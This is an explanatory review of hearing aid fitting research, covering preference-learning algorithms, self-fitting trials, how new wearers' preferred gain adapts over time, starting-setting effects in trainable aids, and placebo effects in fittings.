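*A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (van de Laar and de Vries, 2016) proposes an agent that requires even less of the wearer, who only signals whether she likes the current sound. If she does, the agent stores a few seconds of sound data as an example and updates a probability distribution over possible settings. If she doesn't, it draws a new setting at random from that distribution. Settings that fit her past approvals are most likely to be drawn, but others remain possible. This approach, called Thompson sampling, balances using what the agent has learned against trying alternatives.

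In van de Laar and de Vries's model, the gain can change from moment to moment with the incoming sound, but the parameters that determine it are fixed. If Joan approved of settings around 20 dB for months, the distribution would narrow around that value. When she later complained, the agent would mostly offer her more settings near 20 dB. The researchers tested the method only in simulation. De Vries worked for GN ReSound, a hearing aid manufacturer.

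### Finding the best of a few presets

Vyas and colleagues reduced the number of settings before asking anyone to compare them. They calculated the NAL-NL2 prescription for each of 934 audiograms representative of Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss. Fifteen presets were enough to bring 95% of this population within 5 dB of their own prescription.

Finding a person's favourite among the 15 is a dueling bandit problem. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to divide her money between machines that have paid well and machines she has hardly tried. In a dueling bandit problem, each play is a contest between two options, and the player learns only which one won.

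Vyas and colleagues had 35 people each make 420 comparisons, covering every pair of presets four times, usually in a single three-hour session. For the median person, all four answers agreed for 41% of pairs, three of the four agreed for 40%, and the answers split evenly for 19%. Guessing would produce complete agreement for only 12.5% of pairs, so people did have preferences. But only eight of the 35 had a preset that beat all the others, so the researchers ranked the presets by Borda score, the probability that a preset beats another preset chosen at random. One person's top preset scored only 0.70, and three others scored within 0.05 of it, so for someone like that it matters little which of the four the device picks.

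The algorithm first compares a few widely differing presets to estimate roughly where the wearer's favourite lies. It then runs more comparisons among the leading presets and those near that estimate. It needed a median of 25 comparisons to find a preset whose score was within 0.05 of the best, while the best existing method needed 50.

These figures come from simulated wearers. If a preset had won three of its four duels against another in the study, it had a 75% chance of winning each simulated duel between them. If it had won all four, it won every simulated duel, so the simulated wearers were probably more consistent than real ones. The simulated wearers' preferences also stayed fixed. The algorithm stops testing presets that seem unlikely to win, so in Joan's first week it could eliminate the preset she would have liked best in her third month. The study did not test whether people preferred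 their chosen preset to their own prescription. Two US government agencies funded the work.

### Leaving the search to the wearer

A device can also let the wearer search for the settings she prefers. *Validation of a Self-Fitting Method for Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (Sabin, Van Tasell and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 75 people, most of them new to hearing aids. An audiologist fitted everyone and fine-tuned their settings after they had tried the aids in daily life. For the following month, 37 people kept these settings and could make limited adjustments. The other 38 chose their own settings in an app with loudness and tone wheels like those in Nelson's study. The app started at 0 dB of gain, and each later adjustment started from the wearer's previous setting.

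On average, the self-fitting group chose gain within 1.8 dB of the audiologist's overall and within 5.6 dB in each frequency band. In blind comparisons in daily life, they slightly preferred their own settings to the audiologist's. They also reported better sound quality than the other group, but the two groups did not differ in standard measures of benefit or in how well they understood speech in noise.

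Because the app started at 0 dB, people couldn't have ended up near the audiologist's settings just by staying where they began. However, they had already worn those settings, so they may have been trying to get back to a familiar sound. Other researchers tested the influence of the starting point more directly by having the same wearers train an aid from different starting gains. Three of the four researchers in the self-fitting trial worked for Bose, which made the prototype aid.

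In most randomized trials since 2020, people who fit their own hearing aids did no worse than those who saw an audiologist, according to *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* (Itatani and Zavaglia, 2026). Itatani and Zavaglia also warn that current self-fitting interfaces may not guide people towards the best amplification. The trials mostly used questionnaires and speech tests, which can show that an aid helps but not whether its settings still suit the wearer after their preferences change.

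### When the preference moves

None of the learning trials above ran one learning process for more than six weeks. A commercial aid has to work for years, and over that time a method that averages its data can fall well behind the wearer's preferences. Suppose Joan's preferred gain, measured relative to her original setting, rises by 1 dB a month, from 0 dB at the first monthly reading to 5 dB at the sixth. An aid that set its starting volume to the equal-weight average of these readings would choose 2.5 dB, although she now wants 5 dB. If the rise continued, the gap would grow by half a decibel each month.

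One remedy is to discount old answers. Each month, the aid can update its estimate with the rule

new estimate = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × old estimate

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the latest reading gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In Joan's case, the estimate after six months would be about 4 dB. If her preference kept rising at the same rate, the estimate would stay about 1 dB behind.

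Discounting also makes the estimate noisier. Repeated high-frequency settings in Nelson's study differed by 6.9 dB on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 dB for a single setting if the errors are normally distributed. The table applies this figure to Joan's example, assuming that the errors in separate adjustments are independent. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines the lag and the noise.

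| Method | Estimate without noise (true value 5 dB) | Typical error, one adjustment a month | Typical error, nine adjustments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all months | 2.5 dB | 3.5 dB | 2.6 dB |
| Half the weight on the latest month | 4.0 dB | 3.6 dB | 1.5 dB |
| Latest month only | 5.0 dB | 6.0 dB | 2.0 dB |

With one adjustment a month, discounting old answers doesn't help, because the extra noise cancels out the benefit of a smaller lag. With nine a month, it reduces the typical error by more than 40%. A device therefore needs a lot of data before discounting is useful. If Joan's preference had not changed, discounting would only have made the estimate worse, raising the typical error from 2.4 to 3.5 dB with one adjustment a month.

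The app in Sabin's trial kept only the wearer's latest setting as its starting point, so it responded to each new choice without lag. If she chose badly, she could turn the wheels again. This works for wearers willing to keep adjusting, but it gives up the main attraction of a learning device, which is sparing them repeated adjustments.

A Gaussian process can discount old answers too. One way is to multiply its similarity formula by exp(−|t − t′| / τ), where t and t′ are the times of two answers and τ controls how quickly old ones lose influence. If τ is three months, two answers given one month apart keep 72% of their original similarity, and two given six months apart keep 14%. Uncertainty about settings the wearer tried long ago then rises, so the system has a reason to offer them again. It might offer Joan 25 dB in her third month even though she rejected it in her first week.

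The right values of α and τ depend on how quickly preferences change and for how long. If new wearers' preferences settle within a month, a device could discard the first few weeks of answers and average the rest. If their preferences keep changing for a year, it would have to keep discounting old answers and asking for new ones. If most wearers' preferences never change much, equal weighting is best for most people, and discounting everyone's old answers would make their settings less accurate to benefit the few whose preferences do change.

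## How preferences move as new wearers adapt

Many audiologists would expect Joan's preferred gain to rise over her first year. Keidser and colleagues described the reasoning in 2006: most people lose their hearing over many years, so they are used to a quieter world by the time they get an aid. Fitting software reinforces this expectation by offering reduced gain as a standard option. In the Oticon software that supplied the data for *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, level 1 gives less overall gain and a flatter frequency response, level 3 gives the full prescription, and level 2 is in between.

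The belief combines the claim that new wearers want less gain than experienced wearers with the claim that each new wearer comes to want more. The first could be true without the second, because people who dislike amplification may give up their aids, leaving experienced wearers who liked more gain from the start. To test the second claim, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

### Little sign of change in the early data

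Convery, Keidser and Dillon (2005), in *A review and analysis*, reviewed 14 papers on the subject and reanalysed data from three of them, which had recorded how much gain people used at various times after their fitting. They compared the gain used by 98 new and 77 experienced wearers with what an older formula, NAL-R, would have prescribed for each person. Relative to that prescription, the two groups differed by no more than 2 dB, which was not statistically significant. The new wearers' preferences also did not change over their first 12 months.

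This makes it hard to justify taking 5 or 6 dB off every new wearer's gain, as many manufacturers do. But an average can hide a minority with very different preferences. If a third of new wearers wanted 6 dB less than experienced wearers and the rest wanted the same, the average difference would be only 2 dB. The reanalysis also depended on studies that other researchers had designed for other purposes. Keidser and colleagues noted the following year that nobody had yet tested the belief directly while controlling all the relevant factors.

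### Fifty new wearers followed for 13 months

In a 2008 study of this question, Keidser and colleagues gave 50 new and 26 experienced wearers aids from the same product family, so that differences between products would not be mistaken for differences between people. Each aid had three programs: the NAL-NL1 prescription, a version with less low-frequency gain, and a version with less high-frequency gain. Participants could also adjust the volume. The researchers measured the new wearers' preferred gain and comfortable sound level at one, four and 13 months. They measured the experienced wearers once, at one month.

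Compared with the experienced wearers, the new wearers preferred less gain than prescribed, and the gap grew with the severity of their hearing loss. Those with greater loss preferred more gain over time but had not fully adapted by 13 months. The clinical belief therefore seems to be right about only some new wearers. Keidser and colleagues recommended managing gain adaptation only for people with more than a mild loss.

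Changes in the level that people found comfortable did not account for the changes in their preferred gain, though they should have if preferences had shifted because amplified sound gradually stopped seeming so loud. The loudness ratings Taylor and Mueller describe were also nearly normal after eight weeks, whereas some of the new wearers in the 2008 study were still adapting after a year. Random response errors are not a good explanation either, because they would not push a group's average steadily upwards. At least three possibilities remain: these people had learned to make better use of the extra sound, they had stopped minding some quality of it other than loudness, or they had come to expect that more gain would help.

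Half of all participants, new and experienced wearers combined, preferred a cut in high-frequency gain, and the researchers could not predict from audiological data who would want one. So when Joan complains of sharpness, the audiologist can't tell from her audiogram whether she needs time to adapt or simply likes less treble.

The study has two weaknesses. The researchers measured the experienced wearers only once, so they could not check whether these people's preferences also rose over the year, for instance because repeated visits encouraged everyone to try more gain. They also took the first measurement at one month, when some of the adaptation may already have been over. Hearing Review raises this problem with the research behind NAL-NL2, suggesting that first-time wearers had probably adapted somewhat within days or weeks, before researchers measured their preferences.

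### How NAL-NL2 allows for experience

Keidser and Dillon (2012), in *Siemens Expert Series*, a seminar presented with the manufacturer Siemens, explain how NAL turned these findings into a formula. They had measured the preferred gain of 187 adults from various Australian research projects. On average, these adults preferred 3 dB less gain than NAL-NL1 prescribed, so NAL-NL2 prescribes less overall gain for adults. New and experienced wearers with mild hearing loss preferred the same gain, but among those with moderate loss, new wearers preferred significantly less than experienced ones.

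The reduction for new wearers therefore grows with hearing loss, from zero for a very mild loss up through the moderate range, and then stays constant for severe and profound losses. NAL had no data to support a larger reduction for profound loss, and Keidser and Dillon thought it counterproductive to take more gain from those who need it most. Keeping the reduction constant was thus based on a judgement about what is good for these wearers rather than on their measured preferences.

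For the gently sloping hearing loss in Hearing Review's comparison, the gain reduction for new wearers is 3 dB. Some manufacturers also reduce the gain by only 2 or 3 dB and usually leave the audiologist to restore it. Manufacturers whose aids raise the gain automatically usually start with a much larger cut. The two approaches make sense if there are two kinds of adaptation, one lasting days or weeks and the other many months. A large temporary cut helps a new wearer through the shorter adaptation, while a small lasting cut allows for the longer one.

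The best evidence on how long the slower kind takes comes from NAL's three-year study of 11 people with moderate hearing loss. At visits roughly six months apart, each person selected the program and volume they normally used, and researchers measured the resulting gain. The average gain rose steadily for two years. By then it lay within the 95% confidence interval for experienced wearers with similar hearing, according to Keidser and Dillon. If these 11 people are typical of wearers with moderate loss, a learning aid that stopped updating after three months would miss most of the change.

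However, eleven people is a small sample, and hearing often worsens with age. If a person's thresholds rose by 1 dB a year, a formula that compensates for half the loss would add 1 dB of gain over two years. That is a third of NAL-NL2's 3 dB adjustment, without any effect of getting used to the aid. In studies lasting several years, researchers need to account for changes in hearing before attributing a rise in preferred gain to experience.

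NAL's researchers found no effect of experience in 2005 but had built one into their formula by 2011. Galster and Stevens (2012), in *What's New About NAL-NL2*, point out that the 2008 finding disagrees with several other studies, including the 2005 review. Galster worked for the hearing aid manufacturer Starkey. The results may differ because only people with greater hearing loss adapt, and averaging them with people who have milder loss hides the change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three studies in the 2005 reanalysis, by Horwitz and Turner, tested people with moderately severe loss in the high frequencies.

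The 2008 study deserves more weight because it followed the same people, gave everyone similar aids and looked separately at different degrees of loss. Even so, the effect is small for an individual. If Joan's settings varied as much as those in Nelson's experiment, with a standard deviation of about 6 dB, and her errors were independent, a device would need about 30 settings from her first month and 30 from her second year to measure the difference to within 3 dB with 95% confidence. Researchers can detect a 3 dB change in the average of a large group much sooner than a device could detect it in one wearer.

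### Better hearing with an unchanged preference

Researchers have looked for acclimatization much more often than for gain adaptation. Wentzel and colleagues found 25 studies of new wearers with some form of comparison group. Of the eighteen that tested speech recognition, ten reported an improvement consistent with acclimatization, seven reported none, and one found that people processed speech faster but did not get better at understanding it in noise. Of the eight that used questionnaires, three had positive results, three had them on only some questionnaires, and two found no evidence. The improvements were generally modest.

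The ten positive speech studies vary a good deal in strength. One, by Gatehouse, tested four people. In another, by Dawes and Munro, new wearers as a group did not improve significantly compared with experienced ones. Only those with moderate hearing loss who wore their aids for at least six hours a day did, and after a month they could follow speech in about 3 dB more noise. Wright and Gagné's trial is more convincing. Its 32 new wearers improved by about 2 dB over four weeks, while 15 experienced wearers did not change. Wentzel and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality. They could not combine the results statistically, as planned, because they lacked the data to calculate how much each group had changed. A count of positive and negative studies is therefore the best summary available, although it gives a study of four people the same weight as one of 40.

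Even a clear improvement in speech scores would not show that a wearer now wants different gain. In Horwitz and Turner's study, new wearers listened with the gain fixed at its initial setting. Over 18 weeks, their average benefit rose from 7 to 14 points on a scale similar to percentages, while that of experienced wearers stayed at about 10. Taking this study together with two others, Convery and colleagues found no change in preferred gain. People can apparently get much more out of an aid while still wanting about the same amplification.

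A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that Joan's liking for a gain g depends on how much speech she understands with it, S(g), and how much discomfort it causes her, D(g):

V(g) = S(g) − D(g)

As the gain goes up, Joan understands more but is less comfortable. Her preferred gain is the point where one more decibel would add as much discomfort as understanding, or S′(g) = D′(g). Suppose that after three months she understands five percentage points more at every gain. An extra decibel still helps her only as much as before, so her preferred gain has not moved. It rises only if an extra decibel starts to help her more or bother her less. It could even fall if she learned to understand nearly everything at 20 dB, because going up to 25 dB would then help her less than it used to.

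Studies disagree on whether extra sound becomes more useful with experience. Wentzel and colleagues report that in a 12-week study by Munro and Lutman, scores in the aided ear rose by 1.0 percentage point for speech at 55 dB, 2.6 points at 62 dB and 3.6 points at 69 dB. The larger improvement for louder speech should make more gain more attractive, but it is unlikely to shift anyone's preference by much, because the improvement grew by less than 0.2 points per decibel. Dawes and colleagues later tested a larger group and found no extra improvement at higher levels.

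The study by Dawes and colleagues also shows how far a wearer's impression of her progress can differ from her test results. Over 12 weeks, speech scores rose slightly in new wearers, but they also rose in experienced wearers, probably because both groups had practised the test. On a questionnaire about changes in everyday hearing, however, new wearers reported clear improvement, averaging 20.5 with two aids and 26.2 with one, while experienced wearers averaged −0.2. Reported improvement was almost uncorrelated with the change in speech scores (correlations between 0 and 0.1). The questionnaire may have measured a benefit that the speech test missed, or the new wearers may have expected to improve. Either way, a device could not use a report of better hearing to decide whether to raise or lower the gain.

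### Self-fitted gain that stayed the same

In the studies above, researchers or audiologists chose the initial settings and then asked people what they preferred. Two recent studies recorded what new wearers did when they largely chose their own settings.

Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, followed 15 new wearers in Colorado, whose average age was 70. Each used one of three commercial aids and fitted it with a smartphone app, with no help beyond what the manufacturer provided. The researchers told them to adjust the volume or sound as needed, and measured the gain in the ear canal within five days of the fitting and again after about one, four, six and 13 months. The average gain did not change significantly for soft, normal or loud speech, and it stayed below the NAL-NL2 prescription.

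The gain may have stayed stable because these people found a setting they liked in the first few days and still liked it a year later, or because they never opened the app again. Knoetze and colleagues did not record adjustments, but they interpret the stable gain as a sign that people made few changes after the initial fitting. They also cite research on prescription aids in which only 15 to 20% of wearers gave feedback that led to a change in gain when they had the opportunity. A person may leave a setting alone because she likes it, because she has forgotten how to change it, or because she doesn't know that anything better is available.

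This limits how far the result contradicts the 2008 study. Keidser and colleagues gave participants three programs to choose between and later measured their preferences, so the participants had alternatives at hand and a reason to think about them. Someone who would choose 3 dB more in a direct comparison might never look for it in an app. The Colorado participants also had fairly mild hearing loss, with thresholds averaging about 37 dB, so the 2008 results would predict little adaptation in most of them.

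The sample was also very small by the end. Three people withdrew within three months because they felt the aids did not help them, and others missed visits. The published test statistics imply 16 complete sets of measurements, which would match both ears of the eight people who attended every visit. If individual changes in gain had a standard deviation of 5 dB, the average change among eight people would be uncertain by about ±4 dB. The study could easily have missed a rise of 3 dB, the size of NAL-NL2's adjustment.

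Knoetze and colleagues nevertheless suggest that manufacturers consider raising the gain gradually. That may help people hear more, but the study gives no evidence that these wearers wanted more gain. A device could test whether a wearer does by occasionally offering a blind comparison between the current setting and one a few decibels higher. Records of how often the wearer opened the app and how many hours they wore the aid would also help, since someone who wears an aid all day is more likely to be satisfied with its setting than someone who leaves it in a drawer.

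### Presets that people kept changing

The second study seems to point the other way. Croucamp, Frisby and colleagues (2025), in *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low-Income Communities*, followed 36 people in South Africa, with an average age of 76 and moderate to severe hearing loss. Their aids had four programs: a general one, one with more high-frequency gain, one with more low-frequency gain, and one like the general program but louder at all frequencies. At the fitting, community health workers let each person listen to all four and choose one. Wearers could later change programs with a switch on the aid, and the health workers noted which program was active after two weeks, two months and six months.

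According to the published summary, 29 of 36 participants (80.6%) changed program at least once. But only 26 people had complete records, and 19 of them (73%) changed program while seven kept the same one. Subtracting those seven from all 36 participants gives 29, so the published figure appears to include all 10 people with missing visits as having changed. The true proportion for the whole group is unknown.

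Croucamp and colleagues suggest that people were experimenting as they adapted. Or they may have had no real preference, and used one program or another by chance. The timing of the changes is a partial test of this. The last column of this table shows the proportion of people who would have changed programs between the two visits if their choices at those visits had been unrelated. It is calculated from how popular each program was at each visit.

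| Period | People who had changed program | Expected if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting to 2 weeks | 4 of 29 (14%) | 74% |
| Fitting to 2 months | 11 of 28 (39%) | 73% |
| 2 months to 6 months | 15 of 28 (54%) | 71% |

Most people still had the same program after two weeks, and changes became more common over longer periods. People clearly did not choose afresh at every visit, which counts against pure response noise but does not establish adaptation. Slowly drifting preferences would produce this pattern, but so would stable preferences if people occasionally moved the switch by accident, or tried another program and never went back, because both are more likely over a longer period.

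The loudest program's share fell from six of 35 people at the fitting to four of 29 at six months, though it should have risen if these people had been coming to want more gain. The low-frequency program became the most popular, rising from nine of 35 to 11 of 29, even though almost nobody in the study had a mainly low-frequency loss. Some people may have switched to it because high-pitched sounds bothered them, but the researchers did not ask for reasons. People may also have used the volume control to get more gain without changing program.

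Croucamp and colleagues also report that agreement with the program an audiologist would have recommended fell from 42% to 28% in the left ear. Both percentages are out of all 36 participants, but only 29 attended at six months, which accounts for much of the fall. Among those who attended, agreement fell from 15 of 35 (43%) to 10 of 29 (34%), and the change over the four visits was not statistically significant.

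### People who leave and groups for comparison

Dropouts can create a false trend as well as exaggerate a real one. Suppose five new wearers want 20 dB of gain and five want 26 dB, for an average of 23 dB. If three of those who want 20 dB find their aids too loud and give up, the average for the remaining seven is 24.3 dB. Preferred gain appears to have risen by more than 1 dB, although nobody's preference has changed. Comparing each person's later setting with their own earlier one avoids this error, but it still omits the people who left. In the Colorado study, those who withdrew for lack of benefit may have been the ones whose settings suited them least.

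Dropout could also explain part of the difference between new and experienced wearers in NAL's data, since experienced wearers are all people who did not give up. But people with mild hearing loss can more easily manage without an aid, so they should be at least as likely as others to drop out if they dislike the sound. If dropout were the main cause, new and experienced wearers with mild loss should differ too, but Keidser and Dillon found that they did not. The upward trend in the 11 people they followed also makes it less likely that dropout is the whole explanation.

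Neither of the two recent studies had a comparison group. In South Africa, experienced wearers given the same four-program aids might have switched just as often, and the switching would then have reflected curiosity about a new device rather than adaptation to amplified sound. Wentzel and colleagues excluded 18 of the 43 studies they had found on acclimatization for lacking a comparison group. For preferred gain, a suitable group would be experienced wearers who receive the same new aids and make the same choices on the same dates as the new wearers. If preferred gain rose only in the new wearers, that would point to their inexperience, whereas a rise in both groups would point to the device or the repeated testing.

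Such a comparison could show that new wearers' preferences change, but not how much their final preferences depend on the initial setting. Everyone in the 2008 study began with the same three programs, based on a formula that prescribed more gain than most people ended up preferring. Some of the wearers whose preferred gain rose may have been moving towards a level that suited them, while others may have been getting used to the gain they were given. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to start similar people at different gains and see whether their choices converge.

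## Experiments that changed the starting setting or the explanation given

Researchers can start similar people at different gains. A stronger test is to start the same person twice, once with too much gain and once with too little, and see whether she ends up at the same gain both times. Other experiments keep the sound the same and change only what wearers believe about how the audiologist chose it.

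### The same wearers started high and low

Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008), in *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, gave 22 experienced wearers trainable aids, which learn from the wearer's volume adjustments. The aids started 6 dB above the NAL-NL1 prescription in one trial and 6 dB below it in the other. Each trial lasted 10 to 14 days, and the order was random. The two trained settings were about 9 dB apart on average, which is three quarters of the 12 dB difference between the starting settings. They would have matched if each person had one preferred gain and had trained the aid to it. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of only about 3 dB between people in this gap, so nearly everyone in the analysis must have shown it.

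That analysis covered only 12 of the 22 participants, because the others may have reached the limits of what the aid could learn. Walravens describes an early commercial aid whose volume control reached 8 dB either side of the starting volume. Suppose the aids in this trial had the same range, and a wearer wanted 8 dB more than the prescription. She could reach that volume from the high start, but from the low start the control would stop at 2 dB above the prescription. Her trained settings would differ by 6 dB even though she wanted the same volume both times.

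Leaving such people out removes that error but may introduce another, because those who moved furthest from their starting setting were the most likely to hit a limit. *Trainable Hearing Aids* (Mueller, 2014) reports a smaller effect for the same trial. People settled about 2 to 3 dB above the prescription after the high start and 4 to 5 dB below it after the low one. These figures may include some of the people whom the main analysis left out. By these figures, between a half and two thirds of the difference between the two starting settings remained, which is still a large effect for a setting that wearers could change whenever they liked.

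Doubt about earlier research prompted the trial. According to Mueller, most studies of preferred gain had concluded that people like roughly what NAL prescribes, but nearly all of them had started people at the NAL prescription. He reports that the trained settings from both trials combined averaged within about 1 dB of the prescription. This is weak support for the earlier conclusion, because the two starting settings were equally far above and below the prescription, and people who never touched the control would have produced the same average.

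If three quarters of the difference also remained for first-time wearers, someone like Joan would still have around 4 dB of a manufacturer's 5 dB cut for new wearers after training her aid. Mueller advises clinicians to start as close as possible to the setting they want the wearer to end up with. But everyone in his trial already had hearing aids, and nobody has shown whether first-time wearers would stay closer to the starting setting than experienced wearers do, or move further from it.

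### Four explanations for the gap

The starting setting may have changed what people wanted, since a loud aid may sound normal after several days. Mueller's main evidence against this is that the order of the trials made no difference. Someone who had adapted to the high setting should have found the low start too quiet and turned it up further than someone whose first trial started low. This rules out lasting adaptation, but not adaptation that faded within the first few days of the second trial. People wore the aids for an average of 135 hours per trial, and those who wore them longer did not train them any more or less.

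A later trial makes slow adaptation look even less likely in experienced wearers. Mueller and Hornsby (2014), in *Trainable Hearing Aids*, recruited 20 people who had worn aids for at least two years and were satisfied with them, although their gain for soft speech was well below the NAL-NL1 prescription. The researchers started them on new aids set to the prescription. After training the new aids for two weeks, they were using about 5 to 10 dB more gain for soft and conversational speech than their old aids gave them. If years of listening had fixed their preferences, they should have turned the new aids down to the old level. Their history still had some influence, because people whose old aids were furthest below the prescription tended to train the new ones below it too.

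A second possibility is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value, which can occur without days of listening. Taylor (2009), in *Listener Preferences and Trainable Hearing Aids*, describes a laboratory study by Dreschler and colleagues in which the starting response strongly influenced the final setting people chose, although nobody had used any of the starting responses in daily life.

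*The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments* (Keidser, Dillon and Convery, 2008) followed this up with 24 listeners, who adjusted the bass, treble and overall gain from two different starting responses. They did this five times, each time starting from where they had last stopped. If people always moved a quarter of the way to their ideal, five adjustments would shrink the gap to about 24% of its original size. Taylor reports that the starting response still had a significant effect after the fifth adjustment. A gap of that size could still be detectable, so anchoring remains possible, but the listeners had plenty of chances to correct themselves.

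Half of these listeners then compared pairs of response shapes from within the range they had chosen, ten times per pair. Of the 12, ten could reliably hear the difference between the average settings reached from the two starts, but only three reliably preferred one of them. Those three were also less influenced by the starting point. Three people are too few to establish that pattern, but it would be expected if most listeners find a wide range of settings acceptable and stop when they reach the nearest edge of it. Dreschler and colleagues had suggested the same explanation. Walravens cites a 2007 study by Jenstad and colleagues in which most participants did well on sound quality, loudness and consonant tests anywhere within 10 dB of the prescribed gain, a range wide enough to contain a 9 dB gap.

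But a wide acceptable range can't fully explain the results of the 2008 trial. Participants rated loudness as more appropriate, and were more satisfied with it, when the aid had started low. If both trained settings had been equally acceptable, the ratings should have been about the same. After the high start, some people apparently left the aid louder than they liked, even though they had a volume control.

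The wearers may not have used the control enough. Mueller rejects this explanation because some people trained their aids to 14 dB above or below the prescription. But the control only reached 8 dB either side of the starting setting, which put its limits at those same points, so these people were probably among the ten left out of the main analysis. The later trial is better evidence that wearers do adjust their aids. Everyone made at least 130 adjustments in two weeks, and about half ended 3 dB or more from the starting setting.

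The learning method may also have preserved part of the gap. If the aid records at regular intervals, the trained setting can lag behind the volume the wearer uses. Someone who turned a loud aid down every morning could have listened at nearly the same level in both trials, even though the stored settings stayed several decibels apart.

Two extra measurements after each trial would help separate these explanations. In the first, the wearer repeatedly compares her two trained settings without knowing which is which. In the second, the researchers set the volume at random and ask her to search again for the level she likes best.

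| Explanation | Blind comparison after each trial | New search from a random volume |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to the starting sound | She prefers the setting she has just been wearing | She returns to roughly that setting |
| Anchoring | She prefers the same setting both times | She stops too close to the random volume |
| Wide acceptable range | She hears the difference but has no preference | She stops at the nearest acceptable volume |
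| Too few adjustments, or slow learning by the aid | She prefers the same setting both times | She finds the same volume after both trials |

On present evidence, a wide range of acceptable settings probably explains much of the gap in experienced wearers, and incomplete adjustment explains some of the rest. A longer trial would also help, because two weeks is too short to distinguish a gap that is closing slowly from one that will never close. If the gap kept shrinking at the rate it did in the first two weeks, it would take about five weeks to halve and nearly ten to fall to 3 dB.

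Adaptation may matter more in people new to amplification. Palmer and Zhang (2012) fitted 36 first-time wearers, switching training on immediately for half of them and after four weeks for the rest. By the eighth week, both groups had reduced the gain for soft sounds a little. Mueller puts the loss of audible soft speech at about 4% for those who trained from the first day and 2% for those who waited. A month at the prescribed gain may have made people more willing to keep it. But Palmer and Zhang acknowledge that the first group also had twice as long to train. The two groups did equally well on a speech test and on questionnaires.

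### Two fittings with the same sound

In 2015, Graham Naylor and colleagues compared two ways of fitting hearing aids while keeping the acoustic settings the same. Wu, Dorfler and colleagues modeled their own experiment on this one and summarize it in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* (2024). Each participant went through two fittings of about an hour each. Participants took part in the audiologist's decisions in the "interactive" fitting, but were not asked for their opinions in the "diagnostic" one. They believed that the two processes had produced different settings, but after each fitting they took home aids with the same NAL-NL1 settings and wore them for two weeks.

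Of 24 experienced wearers, 20 clearly preferred one of the two fittings, and the order of the fittings made no difference. Most attributed their choice to the sound, which was the same in both. A device that adjusted its settings based on such explanations would be aiming for an acoustic quality that did not exist.

Of the 16 first-time wearers, by contrast, 13 preferred whichever fitting came second. Wu and colleagues count 34 clear preferences across both groups, which implies that only one first-time wearer preferred the first fitting. If first-time wearers were equally likely to prefer either fitting, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 500 experiments.

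Naylor and colleagues attributed this to acclimatization. New wearers tried the first fitting while amplified sound was still strange and the second after two weeks of practice, so the same sound seemed better. Experienced wearers had little to get used to and showed no such pattern. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers relied on wearers' reports, so they couldn't tell whether people heard better or had merely stopped minding the sound.

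Other explanations would fit too. A first-time wearer also spends those two weeks learning to insert the aids and keep them comfortable, and she may credit the second fitting with the improvement. She may expect a second attempt to be better, particularly if someone has told her that hearing aids take time to get used to. Memory may also matter, because she compares the aid in her ears with one she last wore two weeks ago. Poor memory alone would have affected experienced wearers in the same way, but a new wearer has a more unpleasant first week to remember. Giving people the first fitting again for a third period would help distinguish these explanations. If they liked it as much as the second fitting, that would suggest growing familiarity. If they preferred it to the second, that would suggest they were still adapting or always favour the latest fitting.

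The order effect makes it hard to learn what a single new wearer wants. Suppose Joan tries 20 dB for two weeks and then 25 dB for two weeks, and says that 25 dB is better. She might have said the same of 20 dB if it had come second. Researchers can average out the effect across a group by reversing the order for half of its members, but Joan can't try both orders as a new wearer.

### Preferences without a common direction

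The cause of the experienced wearers' preferences is less clear. In the experiment, people formed preferences between identical aids, but some would probably have done so even if both fittings had followed the same script. Fitting a group twice with the same script would show how many people do this.

Naylor and colleagues also found that people reported more benefit and less disability with the fitting they preferred, by 0.3 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is comparable with the effects of real acoustic changes. But a difference like this could arise by chance, without any influence from the fitting process, because people have better and worse fortnights. If everyone prefers the fitting they wore during their better fortnight, the preferred fittings will have higher ratings. If questionnaire scores correlate at 0.8 from one fortnight to the next, chance alone would produce a difference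 of about 0.5 standard deviations.

In Iowa, Wu and colleagues tested whether a more thorough fitting process biases people in a particular direction. Thirty experienced wearers each had two fittings. The comprehensive fitting took 45 minutes to an hour and included speech tests, loudness tests and measurements in the ear canal, while the streamlined one took about five minutes. Each time, the audiologist programmed a decoy pair of aids, then swapped them for the real pair during a break. The real aids had the same settings in both three-week trials and no working volume control. Measurements in the ear canal afterwards confirmed that the sound had stayed essentially the same.

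Average questionnaire scores did not differ between the two processes, but 22 of the 30 participants preferred one fitting and rated their certainty at around 7 out of 10. Fourteen chose the comprehensive fitting and eight the streamlined one, a split that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues count all 22 as showing a placebo effect, a response to beliefs about a treatment rather than to the treatment itself. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the trial had no group whose two fittings seemed the same. The trial also provides no evidence about new wearers, whom the researchers excluded because of the order effect in the 2015 experiment.

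These preferences still appear when people rate the aids during each trial. *Can in-situ self-reports prevent narrative effects?*, a set of conference slides by Wu, Dorfler and Stangl on the same 30 people, compares ratings of the preferred and non-preferred aids. The ratings differed both in questionnaires at the end of each trial and in phone surveys about the previous three hours. People answered the surveys on the first fitting before trying the second, so they can't have invented the whole difference when the researchers later asked which they preferred. A week with more pleasant company or less background noise could explain the difference just as well as a belief about the fitting.

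### Labels that raise ratings

In studies that described one hearing aid as better, the results favored that aid. Wu and colleagues report that in the trial with "digital" and "conventional" labels, people reported results in daily life that were about 0.4 standard deviations better with the "digital" aid. They also summarize two laboratory studies by Dawes and colleagues, who called one of two identically programmed aids "new" and the other "conventional". Listeners preferred the "new" aid, rated its sound higher and recognized more speech with it. In a 2022 study by Rakita, Goy and Singh, a positive description of the aid also improved ratings and speech scores.

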